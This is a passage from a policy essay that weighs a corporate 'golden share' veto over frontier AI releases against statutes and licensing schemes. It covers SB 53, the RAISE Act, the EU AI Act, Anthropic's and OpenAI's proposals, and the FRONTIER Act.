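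However, the request for renewal could become another occasion for threats. A sunset clause also doesn't prevent quick abuse. The formal designation came only seven days after Hegseth's ultimatum.

A fixed end date could severely weaken safety, because the veto might expire just as models became more dangerous. A developer could also delay a risky release until the veto expired, as Jaguar's bidders could have waited for the government's share to expire. The end date could instead depend on the hazard, as it did for Britain's naval dockyards. An AI charter could keep the veto in force until another body had the legal power and the technical staff to stop a dangerous release.

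## Whether a statute or licence would do the job better

A golden share that stays in force until another body can stop a dangerous release might last for years, because no American law appears to give a regulator a standing power to do so. Lawmakers and developers proposed several such powers in 2026. A statute would bind every developer above its threshold, whether or not the developer agreed, which no share can do. But the leading bill in Congress would let an official threaten a developer with a longer delay than a carefully written charter would.

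### What regulators can stop today

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if harm is imminent, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. The state can seek fines for violations, but SB 53 does not let it order a developer to hold back a model.

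Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill with a "kill switch" in 2024, then revived the idea in September 2026. In November his administration recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, which *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists as a new authority. This is only a recommendation so far, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

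New York's RAISE Act is much the same. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. IAPP's *A view from DC* groups it with California's as a transparency law and notes that an Illinois bill, SB 315, adds independent audits.

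The EU's AI Act goes further by letting the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to fine a developer that refuses. The fine can reach 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's annual revenue would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter pace, so few companies would refuse such a request. But the act mainly covers models placed on the EU market, and a model that a developer keeps for its own researchers may fall outside it.

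The US government has used trade law instead. On June 12, 2026, it restricted Claude Fable 5 with an order to cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models (Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026)). The Commerce Department lifted the order less than three weeks later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), which calls the American approach volatile. The order was fast but poorly matched to the danger, because an American can also misuse a model whose safeguards have failed.

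### The developers' June proposals

Two days before that order, Anthropic had asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous models. LBC (2026) reports that the company complained that the order did not follow the principles of fair, fact-based regulation.

In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes rules for developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The rules would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The framework addresses four risks: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Developers would publish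 a risk report at least every six months and let an independent evaluator review it.

A government agency could seek civil penalties that grow with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue. The framework also offers lawmakers a menu of ways to stop a model. An agency could ban a developer from releasing further models until it corrected a violation, or in extreme cases restrict access to models already in use. It could do so in four situations:

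- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluation.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place.

A judge can check the first three without deciding whether a model is dangerous. If an evaluator got only two days with a model, for example, the agency could delay the developer's next release for that reason alone. An optional safeguard would stop the agency from acting on its own opinion of the risk, much as a private examiner's certificate would limit the holder of a golden share.

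Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI to cars, airplanes and drugs. The analyst Holger Mueller suspected "a market leader that wants to freeze the market," according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block* (2026). The thresholds weaken that charge by exempting small rivals, but a rival would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor.

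OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI, the government's testing body, before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants Congress to override state laws on the same risks.

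Publishing a bad result would embarrass a company and might drive customers away. But OpenAI's foundation has a committee that can halt a release, so the company evidently accepts that someone other than its managers may need to stop a model. The blueprint would not give the government that power, but it would supply most of the evidence that the holder of a golden share would need.

### Two bills and the order of events in court

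In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court, which could suspend the model for an initial 45 days, according to *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026).

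The judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would hurt the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*). The evaluators could also certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. The October draft made going to court the only route, where the June framework had listed it as one of several options, and dropped the framework's suggestion of licensing evaluators.

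Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the power to halt a model "should be guarded against abuse" but that the bar for using it should not be so high that nobody ever does. He promised to revise the wording that overrides state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government must be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with AI are irreversible.

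The main rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, works that way. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It uses nearly the same definition of catastrophe, but the commerce secretary can suspend a model's development, release or internal use before any judge is involved. The secretary can issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order needs a full written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only on a new finding. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones can bring ten years in prison, according to the bill's text from Rep. Trahan's office, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026).

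Courts cannot review a provisional order until the secretary has issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A developer can ask the department for a hearing, but the secretary has 30 days to rule on the request and the order can continue for seven more. Even a company that applied on the first day could remain under the order for 37 days, and if the secretary then let it lapse, no court would examine the evidence for it.

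If each day of delay to a model costs Anthropic $37 million, as assumed earlier, a 37-day delay under the bill would cost it about $1.4 billion. Under a golden share whose objections lapse after five working days unless the government goes to court, the delay would cost about $260 million, plus the cost of any notice period. An official with a private agenda could therefore threaten Anthropic with a larger loss under the bill. The bill partly protects against this by requiring the secretary to notify Congress within three days and barring another provisional order on the same facts.

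| Law or proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | When a court gets involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Nobody | Only over penalties |
| RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Nobody | Only over penalties |
| EU AI Act | In force | The European Commission, through requests backed by fines | If the developer challenges the Commission |
| Anthropic's framework | Proposal | An agency or a court, depending on the option chosen | Before or soon after a model is blocked |
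| OpenAI's blueprint | Proposal | Nobody | Only over other duties |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Draft under revision | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Before the model is suspended |
| FRONTIER Act | In a House committee in September 2026 | The commerce secretary | After a final order |

The differences matter most when a developer is about to do something irreversible. Suppose the developer of the model that helped 20 of 50 novices complete a simulated biological attack once its filters were removed plans to publish the weights on Friday. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI could warn the public, but the company could still publish. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to persuade a judge before Friday that mass casualties were imminent, even though someone would still have to download the weights, remove the filters and obtain a pathogen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary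 could stop publication as late as Thursday night.

The illustrative share clause would also stop it, and on weaker evidence, because the holder would have to show a substantial risk of serious help to non-specialists but not that an attack was close. A company can agree to a lower standard of proof than Congress is likely to set, though few would want to.

### Licences for developers and for evaluators

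Amodei's three comparisons involve different kinds of law. In the United States a regulator must approve a new drug or airliner before the maker can sell it, but carmakers certify their own vehicles and the government orders recalls. Anthropic's framework is closer to the rules for cars.

A licence like the one for drugs would be the surest protection against an irreversible release, because the weights would stay private until an official approved their release. It would also give that official the most bargaining power, as with any rule requiring prior consent. If the licence covered the whole company, losing it would put all of Anthropic's revenue at risk, not just the fifth assumed to depend on one new model.

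The FRONTIER Act mostly avoids this by licensing the evaluators. Large developers only have to register each year, while the biggest must hire a licensed organisation to assess their safety practices at least every six months. If that organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. An official could still pressure an evaluator whose licence the department controls, but that is a less direct way to win a favour from a developer than withholding the developer's own licence.

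### The share and the statute compared

| Point | Golden share | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Only developers that issue one | Every developer above a threshold |
| Democratic authority | An agreement between officials and a company | A vote of the legislature |
| Speed of adoption | Weeks, if the company is willing | Often years |
| Court review | Unclear which court would hear some disputes | Congress can name the court and set deadlines |
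| Resistance to repeal | The holder and the company can end it together | Needs a new act |
| Reach over internal use | As far as the charter provides | As far as the statute provides |
| Exposure to bargaining | When the parties agree the terms, and at each notice | When lawmakers write the rules, and whenever an official can issue an order |

Speed is the best argument for the share. In late 2026, Newsom's administration is recommending a shutdown power that he vetoed in 2024. In Washington, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cites sources who said that only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing, had a chance before 2027. Models may change a great deal while Congress negotiates. A willing developer could write a golden share into its charter within weeks.

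It is uncertain whether the federal government can hold a share without permission from Congress, so the quickest version that would survive a lawsuit might need a private trust to hold it. A larger problem is that developers must agree to the veto, and those most likely to agree are already inclined to be careful. If five of six leading developers signed, customers who wanted a new model sooner could buy it from the sixth.

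A statute's coverage depends on where lawmakers set the threshold, and the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, may set it too high. Like SB 53, it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic's chief architect is right that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer, both would exclude most of them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says the bill would let Commerce raise the threshold by regulation but mentions no power to lower it. Anthropic's proposals use a threshold ten times lower. A golden share could do better here because its charter can use several triggers and a company that wanted the veto to work would have little reason to evade them.

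Supporters of a share can also argue that it binds the company from inside. A charter limits what directors may lawfully do, and it can give an examiner access to a model while engineers are still testing it. But a statute can reach just as far. The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, and an order under it automatically extends to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs, which prevents some evasions that are hard to stop through a charter. A share adds most where a company agrees to something that lawmakers could not easily require, such as a lower threshold for objections or two-person control over the weights.

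A golden share might also outlast an AI safety act. If Congress repealed the act, the veto would remain in the company's charter, and the developer could not remove it alone. But a government that had just repealed the act would probably not use the veto, and could return the share for a dollar. British ministers gave up several golden shares without a vote in Parliament. The argument that a share lasts longer is stronger for a private holder, because its view of the danger does not change with the government.

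Private negotiation is harder to excuse. The full U.S. Steel agreement stayed secret even after the companies signed it. Lobbyists also draft bills in private, as Anthropic did, but a bill has to become public before it becomes law. Calvin and others attacked Anthropic's draft within days of its leak, and the company promised changes before anyone had introduced the bill. Nobody outside the negotiations could have pressed for changes to U.S. Steel's charter in this way.

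A statute does not by itself prevent political bargaining. Italy's conditions on UniCredit and the Defense Department's campaign against Anthropic both rested on statutes. A rule like one in Anthropic's June framework would help, because it would forbid an agency to treat developers differently for reasons unrelated to a model's evaluation or its dangerous capabilities. Congress could apply that rule to every official and developer at once, whereas a group of golden shares would need matching charters.

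For a veto over releases, then, a good statute would be better than a good share, mainly because of coverage and public authority.

### A share that lapses when a statute arrives

A developer could issue a golden share now and have it expire when Congress gives a regulator equivalent powers. Werner found that governments give up special rights more readily when they have a substitute, which suggests that officials might accept this arrangement.

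If the share ended when the president signed an act, there could be a gap before anyone was ready to use the new powers. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write its main rules, and the largest developers would not have to hire an evaluator until a year after Commerce licensed the first one with room for a client. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, makes a related complaint. To avoid a gap, a charter could keep the veto in force until the regulator could order a suspension, and keep the examiner's access to models until a licensed evaluator took over.

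The bill may not allow such an orderly handover. It makes its emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the president, may restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, and makes any other action on that ground unenforceable. This would prevent another improvised order like the one in June if officials gave that reason for it, but it could also block the use of a federal golden share.

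The government might reply that its share rests on a broader ground, a substantial risk of a named harm. The share could then be used against moderate dangers but not the gravest ones, which would be a strange result. A judge might also decide that the objection was really about catastrophic risk, whatever the official called it. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating in the bill what happens to existing shares. The clause restricts only federal officials, so it would not stop a private trust from using a veto.

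A stopgap could also delay the law meant to replace it. Companies could tell Congress that they had already accepted a veto, and members reluctant to act could agree. The charters should therefore require each developer to publish how many notices and objections it has dealt with. That would give Congress evidence of how a veto works in practice and make it harder to claim that an unused share had been a success.

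### A share that protects a company's own safety rules

A more modest share would leave releases alone and prevent a developer from dismantling its own checks. The BAE Systems share is a good model, since it mainly requires the government's consent to changes in particular articles. A developer's charter could require consent before the company:

- abolished its safety committee or took away the committee's power to halt a release
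- ended outside evaluators' access to its models
- stopped publishing a safety framework

SB 53 already provides part of this protection. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic has said the law ensures that commitments to transparency "can't be abandoned quietly." But a company can still abandon its voluntary checks openly. The power of OpenAI's safety committee now rests on an agreement that can be renegotiated. If a golden share protected that power, OpenAI could not remove it without the shareholder's consent, even if an attorney general with other priorities no longer objected.

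The holder would need little technical expertise, because abolishing a committee is a visible corporate act. There would also be few chances for bargaining, because a developer might ask to change its safety structure only once in several years, compared with dozens of notices a year under a veto over releases. Delaying a decision on such a change would not keep a product off the market.

The list should protect institutions and leave the content of the safety policy to the company. Otherwise someone would again have to decide what counts as "weakening" a safeguard. The company should also be able to replace a committee with another body that has the same powers and at least as much independence.

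A backstop cannot stop a dangerous release if the committee approves it or never learns of the danger. It would also do little at a company with weak rules, since it can only preserve the rules in place when the company issues the share. A developer should therefore give its committee real power to halt releases, and give evaluators a right of access, before issuing the share.
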